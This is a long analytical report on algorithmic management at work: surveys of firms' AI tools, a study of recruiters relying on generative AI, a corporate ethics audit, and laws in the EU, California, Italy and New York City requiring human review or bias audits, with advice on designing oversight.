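| Type of tool | United States | Four European countries | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the 15 | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| Instructs workers | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitors workers | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluates workers | about 90% | 35% | 11% |

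These figures include firms that use only simple software, such as a program that allocates shifts, so they do not measure how many firms use AI. The OECD attributes the high rates to its broad definition. The countries differ more clearly in the number of tools per firm. According to the OECD's *AI and work*, 76 per cent of US managers said their firms provided ten or more of the 15 tools, while European firms most often had three to five.

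Nearly two-thirds of the managers whose firms used such tools had at least one concern about them. The most common, raised by 28 per cent, was that nobody knew who would be accountable for a wrong decision. Twenty-seven per cent said they could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations, and the same share thought it did not adequately protect workers' health. Managers who can't follow the logic are in a similar position to the Dutch civil servants who saw a high risk score without the reasons for it.

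Even so, 60 per cent of managers thought the tools had improved their decisions. They said they had more information, decided faster and had more autonomy, but these don't guarantee better decisions. US managers commonly believed that the tools reduced bias, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase. The survey had no independent measure of bias, so it can't show who was right.

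Nearly 90 per cent of managers said their firms had at least one safeguard, such as an impact assessment, regular software audits, guidelines, an ethics officer or board, a complaints channel or consultation with workers. Guidelines were the most common, used by 46 to 91 per cent of firms depending on the country. Almost two-thirds of firms consulted workers or their representatives. However, TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, points out in its response, *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), that firms mainly consulted managers.

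If the figures for safeguards and concerns describe the same managers, at least half of them had both a safeguard and a concern. This doesn't prove that the safeguards failed, because firms may have introduced them in response to managers' worries, and an audit may reveal problems that nobody had noticed. But it means that having a safeguard is weak evidence that the people using the software trust it.

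The survey also can't show how good the safeguards were. A mid-level manager may not know whether anyone audits the software, and she can truthfully report that her firm has guidelines even if nobody reads them. The OECD says researchers still need to measure whether these safeguards work.

### What recruiters thought they controlled

In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiting professionals about their use of generative AI, which produces text such as job descriptions and interview summaries. The interviews took place between September and December 2025 and lasted about an hour each. Most recruiters said that they made the hiring decisions and that AI handled only minor tasks, and one called herself "the deciding factor".

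Their descriptions of their work suggest that they decided less than this. Each row below comes from a different recruiter:

| Stage | What the AI did | What the recruiter did next |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the interviews | Turned a conversation with the hiring manager into questions and scoring rubrics | Changed little |
| First screening | Filtered out applicants | Didn't necessarily double-check |
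| Choosing whom to interview | Approved about 15% of candidates | Moved them forward "almost blindly" |
| Reporting on the interview | Summarised the candidate's answers | Put the summary in the file for the hiring manager, who rarely saw the transcript checked |

All four recruiters could say that a person made the final choice, but a person can choose only among the candidates who reach that stage. Suppose 1,000 people apply, an AI agent approves 150 and nobody reads the other 850 files. In practice, the recruiter then has authority over only the 150 approved applicants, and she detects none of the good applicants whom the AI wrongly rejected.

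The recruiter who moved candidates forward "almost blindly" still felt in control because she was responsible and the bot did only what she told it to do. She did set its instructions, but under the ICO's guidance, designing a system doesn't count as human involvement in a decision about a particular person.

Mistakes in a scoring rubric are harder to catch than mistakes in a recommendation. A recruitment director said his team had used an AI-generated rubric without reviewing it. The seventh item didn't belong, and it distorted the ranking of candidates. An interviewer who follows such a rubric carefully will repeat its mistake with every candidate. The problem won't show up in the firm's override rate, because there is no AI recommendation to override.

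Many recruiters also had little say in whether to use AI. One recruiter's company planned to make raising productivity with AI a corporate goal for the following year. This pressure may discourage people from questioning the software, much as the HR and banking professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed were unwilling to challenge their employers' guidelines.

Some recruiters worried about losing skills. A junior recruiter was trying to depend less on ChatGPT in case she lost access to it. Another admitted that she would learn more about a technology from proper training than from reading out screening questions that AI had written. Others had gained skills, including one who learned to write spreadsheet formulas with ChatGPT's help. Losing the skill of judging candidates matters more for oversight, because reviewers need it to spot the AI's mistakes.

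Because applicants were using AI, recruiters became suspicious of résumés that matched the job too well, and several relied instead on "gut instinct" or a sense of who would fit the company's culture. Surati and colleagues warn that this may increase bias, which many of the same recruiters had hoped AI would reduce.

The study is good evidence that people can feel in control while AI shapes much of what they see, but it can't show how common this is. The researchers interviewed 22 people who already used generative AI for hiring. They recruited 19 by contacting 560 people through LinkedIn, and the other three through acquaintances and referrals. The participants differed in how much work they gave to AI. One didn't trust it to screen candidates at all, and another wanted no AI in the interview process.

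The researchers did not watch anyone work or check the AI's output, so their only evidence of the AI's influence is what recruiters said. The study therefore can't show that hiring got worse. The researchers report that poorly matched hires were increasing staff turnover, but the supporting quotations come from a single recruiter.

### An ethics audit at AstraZeneca

An outside auditor may notice things that staff overlook in their own work. For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) followed the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent an audit of its AI governance. They attended meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people.

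AstraZeneca published ethical principles for data and AI in November 2020. It then wrote more specific rules for applying them, compiled an online playbook, and set up an internal advisory service and a board to review high-risk uses. In late 2021 it hired a professional services firm to check whether its staff were following the principles. The auditors examined the company's governance as a whole and looked at some projects in depth. They questioned employees and reviewed documents, but did not test any AI system.

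The company first had to decide what counted as AI. Its internal auditors feared that a narrow definition would miss risks, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would add bureaucracy to methods they had used for years. The company settled on a list of examples. The rules covered an automated test that assigned patients to arms of a clinical trial, but not an ordinary statistical test in a data analysis.

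This was practical, but it did not give the company a complete inventory of its AI systems. The auditors therefore relied on the business to identify projects for in-depth review. That is a serious weakness if managers are more likely to put forward well-documented projects, or if they don't realise that a system counts as AI. One manager told the researchers that his team was "not doing any AI projects", only large-scale analytics with standard statistical methods.

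Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2022) report in *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* that employees spent about 2,000 hours on the audit, on top of the auditor's fee. About four full-time staff had also been working on AI governance since the company published its principles. A claims department could recheck 40,000 decisions in 2,000 hours, at three minutes each. This would reveal more about wrong decisions, but an audit of procedures can show whether anyone is responsible for correcting them.

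AstraZeneca got feedback on its procedures, and one employee said that working with the AI ethics team had prompted new ideas about a project. But this is a self-report, and no measurement shows whether any AI system became fairer or more accurate. Mökander and Floridi list measuring actual outcomes among the main difficulties for large companies in such audits. Mökander and colleagues explain that fairness is hard to quantify and that counting procedures can turn governance into box-ticking. They suggest using indicators mainly to start discussions about ethics, but a company that did this could not tell whether 2,000 hours of work had reduced any harm.

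AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, and three of the five researchers on the second paper worked for the company. They describe its problems openly, but they had an interest in presenting the work as worthwhile.

Unlike Amsterdam with Smart Check, the auditors did not compare results between groups, so an audit like this one could easily miss a biased model.

### Boards, impact assessments and training

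AstraZeneca's review board for high-risk uses could in principle stop a bad project. Mökander and colleagues describe its purpose but do not report how many projects it changed or rejected, so their account does not show whether it made a difference. Amsterdam's Participation Council did change the design of Smart Check, but this is only one case.

Impact assessments depend on people agreeing about what counts as a risk. AstraZeneca classified systems as low, medium or high risk, based on the harm they could do and how far they acted without human judgement. Research staff tended to think of risks to patients, while commercial staff thought of financial and contractual ones. Two departments could therefore fill in the same form honestly and rate similar systems differently. Mökander and Floridi recommend using the same legal checks throughout a company but adapting open-ended questions about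 risk to each department. This would suit how departments work, but it could make their risk ratings harder to compare.

None of this evidence measures whether an assessment prevents harm. Amsterdam's assessments did not stop Smart Check from treating some groups unfairly, though they may have prevented worse harm.

Staff also have to know that the rules exist. AstraZeneca took more than six months to write its principles and another year to introduce them across the business. During the audit, staff in some parts of the company still had not heard of the document that explained how to apply them. A survey like the OECD's would count such a company as having guidelines. The experiment with the ACM's code of ethics suggests that even staff who have read a code may not act differently.

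Firms can also mean different things by "training". One recruiter told Surati and colleagues that her company trained all new team members to use its AI bots because the bots had been so successful. Such training may help people work faster without making them better at recognising a wrong result. Surati and colleagues suggested training recruiters to explain their reasoning before they see the AI's output, but did not test this.

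### Governance and better results

The OECD surveyed 5,334 workers and, separately, 2,053 firms in finance and manufacturing across seven countries, according to its *Using AI in the workplace* (2024). It found that training and worker consultation were associated with better outcomes for workers. Well-run firms may be more likely both to consult staff and to introduce AI competently, so the association does not show that consultation itself improves the results of AI.

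Suppose there are 100 well-run firms, of which 80 consult their workers, and 100 badly run firms, of which 20 do. AI benefits workers in 90 per cent of the well-run firms and 50 per cent of the badly run ones, and consultation has no effect at all:

| | Well-run firms | Badly run firms | Firms where workers benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult workers | 80 | 20 | 82 of 100 |
| Don't consult workers | 20 | 80 | 58 of 100 |

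A survey would show a 24-point advantage for firms that consult, even though no firm's result would change if it stopped consulting. Researchers can adjust for things they have measured, such as a firm's size, but the quality of its management is much harder to measure.

The link may also come partly from how people answer surveys. Workers who like their employer may be more likely both to remember being consulted and to say that AI has improved their jobs. The two answers would then be correlated even among workers who had received the same training and used the same software. The OECD's survey of managers has a similar weakness, because the same manager described her firm's safeguards and judged the quality of her own decisions.

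Consultation may still work. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which workers, managers and works council representatives discussed a new technology and agreed on a design that they thought would preserve productivity gains and improve workers' jobs. This shows that consultation can change a plan, but the benefits were the participants' predictions, and Milanez calls for studies with more people and in other industries and countries.

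The OECD is repeating its surveys of workers and employers in 2026. A second round could provide better evidence if it returned to the same firms and compared those that had introduced consultation since the first round with those that had not. It would be more convincing still if it measured results using records of errors, complaints or staff turnover instead of the same people's opinions.

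## Laws on human review and bias audits, and compliance with them

Firms adopted many of the safeguards in those surveys voluntarily, but laws now require some of them. The effect of such a law depends partly on how heavily an employer must rely on software before the law applies.

Suppose a warehouse's software gives a worker a low productivity score and recommends dismissing her. The software might send the dismissal itself, a manager might approve it after glancing at the score, or the manager might weigh the score against her attendance and her supervisor's notes. A law that covers only decisions made solely by software applies to the automatic dismissal but not to the careful decision. It applies to the quick approval only if a court treats the manager's approval as a formality. An employer may therefore avoid such a law by adding a reviewer who approves recommendations without assessing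 them, unless someone checks what the reviewer does.

### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. When an employer relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

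The article does not describe the reviewer, but European data protection authorities did so in guidelines they adopted in 2018. Human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam court that found Uber's human involvement little more than symbolic took a similar approach. The authorities also accept in the guidelines that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to sift them. An applicant the software rejects might then get a human review only if she asks for one.

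In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score counted as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, neither company would have had to explain much, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender did not know how the score worked.

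A company that supplies hiring scores could be in the same legal position as SCHUFA. If an employer rejects almost everyone who scores below 60, the score may legally count as the decision, even if a recruiter sends the rejections. The ruling gives less guidance about an employer that follows its tool 80 per cent of the time, because in that case a low SCHUFA score led to a refusal almost every time.

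In February 2025 the court added that people can ask for an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data. Sending them a complicated formula is not enough. Companies that breach Article 22 risk fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and people can claim compensation for damage.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

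The AI Act applies to systems it classes as high-risk, whether or not a decision relies solely or primarily on them. These include systems that filter job applications, evaluate candidates, monitor workers or inform decisions about promotion and dismissal. A system that does not materially influence decisions can fall outside this class, unless it profiles people.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before introducing the system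 at work. Article 86 lets people ask what role the system played in a decision that seriously affects them.

These requirements involve much more than a signature, but the Act sets no minimum error-detection rate or review time per case. The experiment with AI-trained physicians suggests that awareness of automation bias is weak protection on its own. An employer could therefore appoint a trained and fully authorised reviewer who still misses most errors.

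The duties for employment systems start on 2 December 2027. In *Nuove regole per IA e lavoro*, a commentary on Italian employment law, Dagnino attributes the delay to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Deployers that breach Article 26 will then face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who get work through apps such as Uber's, whether or not they are employees. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that software makes or supports, and can request a review of the most serious ones. The platform must reply to a review request in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, compensate the worker.

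The directive requires reviewers to have the competence, training and authority to override the software, and it forbids the platform to dismiss or discipline them for doing so. None of the other laws described here protects reviewers so explicitly. This protection could matter a lot if reviewers accept recommendations they doubt because an override is riskier for them, as in the earlier example about blame. At least every two years, the platform must also evaluate how its automated decisions affect workers, with the workers' representatives taking part.

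EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In mid-August, Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, described progress across the EU as slow. The Czech government expected its main provisions to apply from 1 January 2027, a month after the deadline. Germany was still drafting its law in May 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). The Italian government (2026) sent a draft decree to parliament at the end of July. *A window of opportunity at risk*, an essay on Germany, argues that the debate there has increasingly narrowed to legal classification, which may leave less attention for the rules on algorithms.

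A directive does not normally bind private companies until a country puts it into national law, so a driver in a country that misses the deadline will still have to rely mainly on the GDPR to challenge a deactivation.

### California's SB 947

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. It covers discipline and dismissal, but not hiring, pay or promotion. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which has a different trigger for each duty:

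- An employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone.
- If it relies primarily on the system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. It must also give the employee a written notice along with the decision and, if she asks, describe her own data that the system used.
- If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

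Summaries often describe these triggers imprecisely. In Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), the bill's sponsor describes human oversight as required when employers use such systems to "assist" in these decisions. An article in the National Law Review describes the notice as applying to any decision in which a system "played a role". An analysis by the California Legislature shows that an earlier version required review whenever an employer used the output to assist in a decision, so the imprecision may come from old drafts. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) describes the triggers correctly.

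The enacted law doesn't define "primarily". The manager who weighs the warehouse worker's score against her attendance and her supervisor's notes could plausibly say that the score was not the main reason for his decision, in which case he owes her no notice. If someone takes legal action and shows that the employer used a system, the employer has to prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. That helps the worker, but without a notice she may never learn that the employer used one. The clause on the burden of proof also refers to "a disciplinary or deactivation decision" where one would expect "termination", so employers could dispute whether it covers terminations.

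The reviewer can block use of the output by finding it misleading, but the law requires only "a human" and doesn't mention competence, training or authority. The law also lets the reviewer corroborate the decision with the same data that produced the score. If the warehouse worker's scanner missed half her work, a reviewer who compares the score with the scanner's records will find that they agree. Personnel files, examples of her work or witness interviews would be more likely to reveal the fault, but the law makes these optional. California Legislature documents from June 2026 show that the bill then called for an "independent investigation", but the final text doesn't include that phrase.

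### Italy's Legislative Decree 179

Italy's decree has applied since 23 October 2026, more than a year before the AI Act's employment duties. It bars employers that use AI from relying solely on automated processing for final decisions on hiring, changing or ending a contract, discipline and performance assessments. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Italy’s Legislative Decree No. 179 Addresses AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), a person with "effective and autonomous decision-making authority" must make the final decision. The employee cannot waive this requirement by consenting.

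A dismissal or other decision that breaches the rule is void. Under Italian law, a void dismissal normally entitles the worker to reinstatement with back pay, so a fake review could cost an employer far more than the $500 penalty in California. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* warns that formal approval may not be enough and advises employers to document what the decision-maker did. No court rulings yet show how much documentation judges will expect.

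Employees can also ask for an intelligible explanation from a person, including how AI affected the decision and the main factors the employer considered. This is broader than the description of the employee's data that California's law provides for. If the warehouse worker learns that the software used her picking speed and absences, she still doesn't know which led to her dismissal.

The decree excludes searching for and selecting candidates, even when the software rejects someone. Dagnino calls this pragmatic, because candidate selection is one of the main uses of AI and early users often involve no human in it. But he points out that rejection has the same effect on a candidate at any stage, and asks whether an employer could let software cut the field to two and then have a person choose between them on the AI's recommendation. In that case, 998 of 1,000 applicants would be rejected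 without a human decision under Article 41.

Automated rejections can be illegal despite the exclusion, because the GDPR and discrimination law still apply. Dagnino therefore sees the decree as a modest addition to the GDPR. It mainly removes the exception for decisions necessary for a contract, and only for the final decisions it covers. He also worries that employers could use the decree's vague term "final decision" to avoid the ban outside recruitment. A lawyer interviewed in Avvenire's *Intelligenza artificiale e obblighi aziendali* (2026) doubts whether the decree's right to an explanation covers candidates, who are not yet workers.

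Another Italian decree, number 160 of September 2026, creates a criminal offence related to using high-risk AI and omitting human oversight measures, according to Legal 500's *Artificial Intelligence And Work* (2026).

### Comparing the laws

| | GDPR Article 22 | EU AI Act | Platform Work Directive | SB 947 | Decree 179 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Any with legal or similarly significant effects | Hiring, work allocation, monitoring, promotion, dismissal | Platform work | Discipline and dismissal | Final decisions on hiring, contracts, discipline, assessment and dismissal |
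| Trigger | Sole reliance, or a score on which others draw strongly | Use of a high-risk system | Decision taken or supported by software; a human must decide the gravest | Ban: sole reliance. Other duties: primary reliance | Sole reliance |
| Reviewer | Authority and competence, under guidelines | Competence, training, authority and support | The same, plus job protection | "A human" | Effective and autonomous authority |
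| Notice | That solely automated decisions take place | Before workplace use, and to people affected | By the first working day | With the decision | Before employment begins |
| Explanation | How the system used the data | AI's role and main reasons | Reasons for the decision | The employee's own data | AI's effect and main factors |
| Remedy and enforcement | Challenge, compensation, fines | Complaints, fines | Review, correction or compensation | $500 civil penalty per violation | Void decision |

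None of these laws requires an employer to measure how many wrong recommendations its reviewers catch. The platform directive comes closest, because it requires regular evaluations of effects on workers. An employer could satisfy the others with good records of authority, training and procedure, without knowing whether its reviewers prevent any unfair dismissals.

### Objections to the laws

Employers complain about scope and cost. CDF Labor Law considers SB 947's definition of an automated decision system very broad. The definition includes statistical models that produce a simple score, so an employer may have to check ordinary attendance or productivity software as well as AI. Newsom vetoed a predecessor, SB 7, in 2025, objecting partly to broad notification duties. Fisher Phillips' *California bills would require human review of AI firings and 90-day notice* (2026) notes that SB 947 instead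 called only for notice after the event.

An employer could also argue that compulsory review will make its decisions worse, and the experiments partly support this where an AI is more accurate than the staff. The argument is weaker for dismissals because, as with the insurer's denied claims, review can be worthwhile even when it adds more errors than it corrects. Wrongly dismissing someone who depends on her wages will often do much more harm than keeping someone the employer had good reason to dismiss.

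Worker advocates think the protections are too weak. A critique of SB 947 in the National Law Review points out that employees cannot sue under the law for lost wages or emotional distress. They can sue on the state's behalf for civil penalties, but otherwise depend on the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that an earlier version would have let workers sue for damages and the legislature also removed the duties concerning "deactivation". Because the law covers only employees, it excludes most gig workers. A union can also waive it explicitly in a collective agreement that provides other protection from algorithmic management.

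The small penalty could make non-compliance profitable. If an hour of review costs $60 and skipping it risks one $500 penalty, an employer saves money on average by skipping it when the state penalises fewer than 12 per cent of violations. The real deterrent may be stronger, because courts can also award punitive damages and legal fees, and an employer could commit several violations in one case.

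The Italian union leader Pietro Serbassi, in Il Giornale del Lazio's *Roma* (2026), considers continuous training the decisive measure and fears that untrained managers will simply carry out the software's recommendations. He has a point, since a manager with full authority to refuse a recommendation may still not know enough to see that it is wrong.

### What New York City's bias audit measures

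Since July 2023, New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. It doesn't require anyone to review individual decisions.

The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other evidence. An employer that says it gives a score and an interview equal weight may therefore fall outside the law, much as the Californian manager could deny relying primarily on the output.

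If the tool selects or classifies candidates, the auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, dividing each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares the shares of each group that score above the median. This can miss a gap among the highest-scoring candidates. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and 50 of each score above the median, which gives a perfect ratio of 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20, five women and 15 men, the ratio for interviews is 5% / 15%, or 0.33.

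The audit does not cover age or disability, and it measures the tool's results, not whom recruiters finally choose. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although it may face a claim under other discrimination laws.

The law's notice also has limits. New York City's rules do not require employers to provide an alternative selection process, although Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes applicants as having the right to request alternative methods.

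### Compliance in New York

Few employers published audits. In September 2023, Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* that searches and tips from lawyers and auditors had turned up results from only five companies.

In a larger count, *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 per cent) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3 per cent). Employers with no posted audit did not necessarily break the law, since some used no such tool and others may have decided that their tool fell outside the definition. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has violated the law or is exempt.

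The published audits are also a poor guide to how fair hiring tools are. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.6 has a reason to stop using the tool, decide that the law doesn't cover it, or risk a small fine rather than publish evidence that a rejected applicant could use. The average published ratio could then look good even if most tools had large gaps between groups.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The Office of the New York State Comptroller (2025), in *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance. If all 17 were real violations, the department detected only about 6 per cent of them. However, the violations are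 unconfirmed and one company can account for several instances, so it does not follow that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law.

The department relied largely on complaints and received only two about these tools in the two years. The auditors also found that the city's 311 helpline misdirected three-quarters of their test calls. According to the Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. A lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because applicants often don't know that a tool has screened them and so are unlikely to complain.

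The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city promised to improve it. In April 2026, RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) still predicted tougher enforcement, so apparently no well-known case had yet followed the promise.

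This record makes California's small penalty look more worrying. If California penalised one violation in 17, an employer's expected penalty for skipping a $60 review would be about $29. California might do better, because its employers carry the burden of proof once someone shows that they used a system. But its Labor Commissioner will have the same difficulty finding employers that do not send notices.

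### Mobley v. Workday

Existing discrimination law can also apply to automated hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through a platform run by the software company Workday and was rejected each time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggests that no recruiter had read his application. Workday denies that it makes hiring decisions and says its customers do.

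In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed Mobley to pursue the claim that Workday acted as the employers' agent. The judge considered it plausible that the software took part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, unlike a spreadsheet that only sorts them. In May 2025 she preliminarily approved a nationwide collective action on age discrimination, which other applicants aged 40 and over can join.

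These rulings concern what Mobley may try to prove, and no court has found that Workday's tools discriminated. The litigation was still ongoing in October 2026. If the claim succeeds, a vendor cannot avoid liability just because its customers formally make the decisions. Evidence of how often recruiters depart from the software's recommendations could then matter to both sides.

### Effects on hiring and dismissal

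No published study appears to link any of these mandates to a change in who gets hired or dismissed. The New York studies measure posted documents and enforcement, so they cannot show whether more women or older people got jobs because of the law, or whether any employer improved a tool after an audit.

Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers responded to Local Law 144 by avoiding automated tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing the law. Whether this helped applicants depends on what replaced the tools. If an employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.75 goes back to recruiters whose ratio is 0.65, hiring becomes less equal, and the employer no longer needs an audit.

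A researcher could estimate a law's effect by comparing employers it covers with similar ones it doesn't, before and after it takes effect. If women's share of interviews rose from 40 to 43 per cent at New York City employers and from 41 to 43 per cent at similar New Jersey employers, the law's estimated effect would be the difference between the two increases, or one percentage point. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. Many firms hire in both places, so the law may have changed their practices in New Jersey too.

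California offers a better opportunity to measure a law's effect because SB 947 does not take effect until July 2027. Employers or the state could start recording now how often software recommends dismissal, how often a reviewer rejects the recommendation, and how many dismissals a tribunal or arbitrator later overturns. Without figures from before that date, researchers will find it hard to tell whether the law prevented any wrongful dismissals.

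## How to arrange oversight and safeguards for a managerial decision

An employer that complies with these laws still has to decide which files a person reads, how long she gets for each, and what result would make it switch the software off. The evidence for such choices is thin. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most work on oversight consists of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks or of conceptual argument. It therefore helps to label each element of an arrangement by its support:

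- Outcome evidence: a study measured better decisions or results, sometimes in a different kind of work.
- Reasoning: an argument or a past failure supports the element, but nobody has measured its effect.
- Law alone: a law requires the element, and there is little other reason to expect it to change outcomes.

### Sorting the decision

The right amount of review depends on how much harm an error would do, whether anyone can undo it, how many decisions there are, and whether the reviewer has information the AI lacks.

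| | Stock ordering | Shortlisting applicants | Dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from one error | Small: empty shelves or surplus goods | Moderate: a lost chance of a job | Severe: lost wages and reputation |
| Can anyone undo it? | Usually, with the next order | Until the interview places are full | Only partly, even with reinstatement |
| Volume | 10,000 orders a day | 2,000 applications a year | 12 cases a year |
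| What the reviewer may know | New demand that past sales do not show | What a badly transcribed applicant said | The worker's explanation, or a faulty scanner |

Giving a reviewer more time will not make her useful if she is less accurate than the AI and has no information that it lacks. If she does have such information, the time worth spending on a correction depends on how much harm the error would do, though there may be too many decisions for anyone to spend that long.

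When a decision has severe consequences and is made often, the organisation should reduce the number of cases it handles at once before it reduces the review each case gets. Robodebt sent more than 20,000 notices a week, and investigating each one for an hour would have taken 500 full-time officers. A department with 50 officers could have sent 2,000 properly investigated notices a week and left the rest until later.

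### Testing the assumptions behind the review

The EDPS lists twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight. An employer can turn each of them into a check, here for a hiring tool:

| About | Mistaken assumption | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | The system will meet only the conditions it was built for | Try accents, bad microphones and unusual careers |
| Technology | It will hand unusual cases to a person | Submit a garbled recording and see who receives it |
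| Interaction | Automation does not influence the reviewer | Compare her decisions with and without the score |
| Interaction | A supervised decision is not automated | Count the rejected files that nobody opened |
| Interaction | The reviewer has the authority to decide | Ask what happened to people who overrode the tool |
| Interaction | People and machines do better together | Measure each alone and both together |
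| Interaction | The reviewer has the means to override | Time an override and an acceptance |
| Interaction | Explanations improve oversight | Test them with wrong scores as well as right ones |
| Interaction | Oversight makes up for a poor system | Set a minimum accuracy for the tool alone |
| Behaviour | The reviewer knows what to do | Have her state the grounds for an override |
| Behaviour | She is able to do it | Compare her workload with the time a careful review takes |
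| Behaviour | She intends to do it properly | Look at her targets and bonus |

The EDPS supports most of these with a single case each. In Poland, for example, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories between 2014 and 2019. Advisers at the employment offices could override it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Such cases show that an assumption can fail, but not how often, so the list is more useful as a set of things to test than as findings. Explanations, for instance, helped in some experiments and did harm in others. In one experiment that the EDPS cites, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants, and wrong recommendations with simple, easily read explanations significantly lowered their accuracy.

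*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls human oversight "fictional" when the reviewer cannot in practice exercise independent judgment. It recommends explicitly testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection they need. An employer could test all five at once by giving a reviewer a case with a planted fault and checking whether she finds it, whether she overrides the tool, and whether her manager accepts the override without complaint.

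Deployers can use the template by Gaube and colleagues to record the answers. They first describe the task, the AI system, its users and the organisation around them. For each layer of oversight, they then describe the overseers' goals, tools, powers and reporting lines, and finally how the overseers monitor the system, assess risk, decide and intervene.

The researchers' completed hiring example has two gaps that an employer should fill. First, the overseers decide for themselves when to intervene, so no result obliges the technician to stop the scoring module. An employer could set a numerical trigger for doing so. Second, the example includes no measurable result for the oversight itself, although the template has a place for one. An employer could enter a target detection rate for the manager there. The employer should probably also let the manager pause the tool for her own vacancy,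 since in the example she can only ignore its scores.

The template is based on reasoning. The researchers tried it on four examples they wrote themselves, which shows that people can fill it in but does not show that it improves their decisions.

### Stock ordering

Suppose a retailer's software places 10,000 orders a day. A buyer who spent five minutes reviewing each one would need 833 hours. Reviewing only the 1 per cent that involve new products or unusual quantities would take her about eight hours.

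The evidence favours this lighter review. Kesavan and Kushwaha found that overrides reduced profit overall but helped with products in their growth stage. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) also cites a field experiment in which an algorithm limited both stock-outs and inventory better than human buyers did.

The same paper describes a way to use the buyer's knowledge without letting her replace the forecast. She enters an adjustment for information the algorithm lacks, and the algorithm includes it in its calculation. If a school is about to open next to a shop, for example, she enters the extra demand she expects from pupils, and the software calculates the order. The retailer can later compare her estimate with actual sales.

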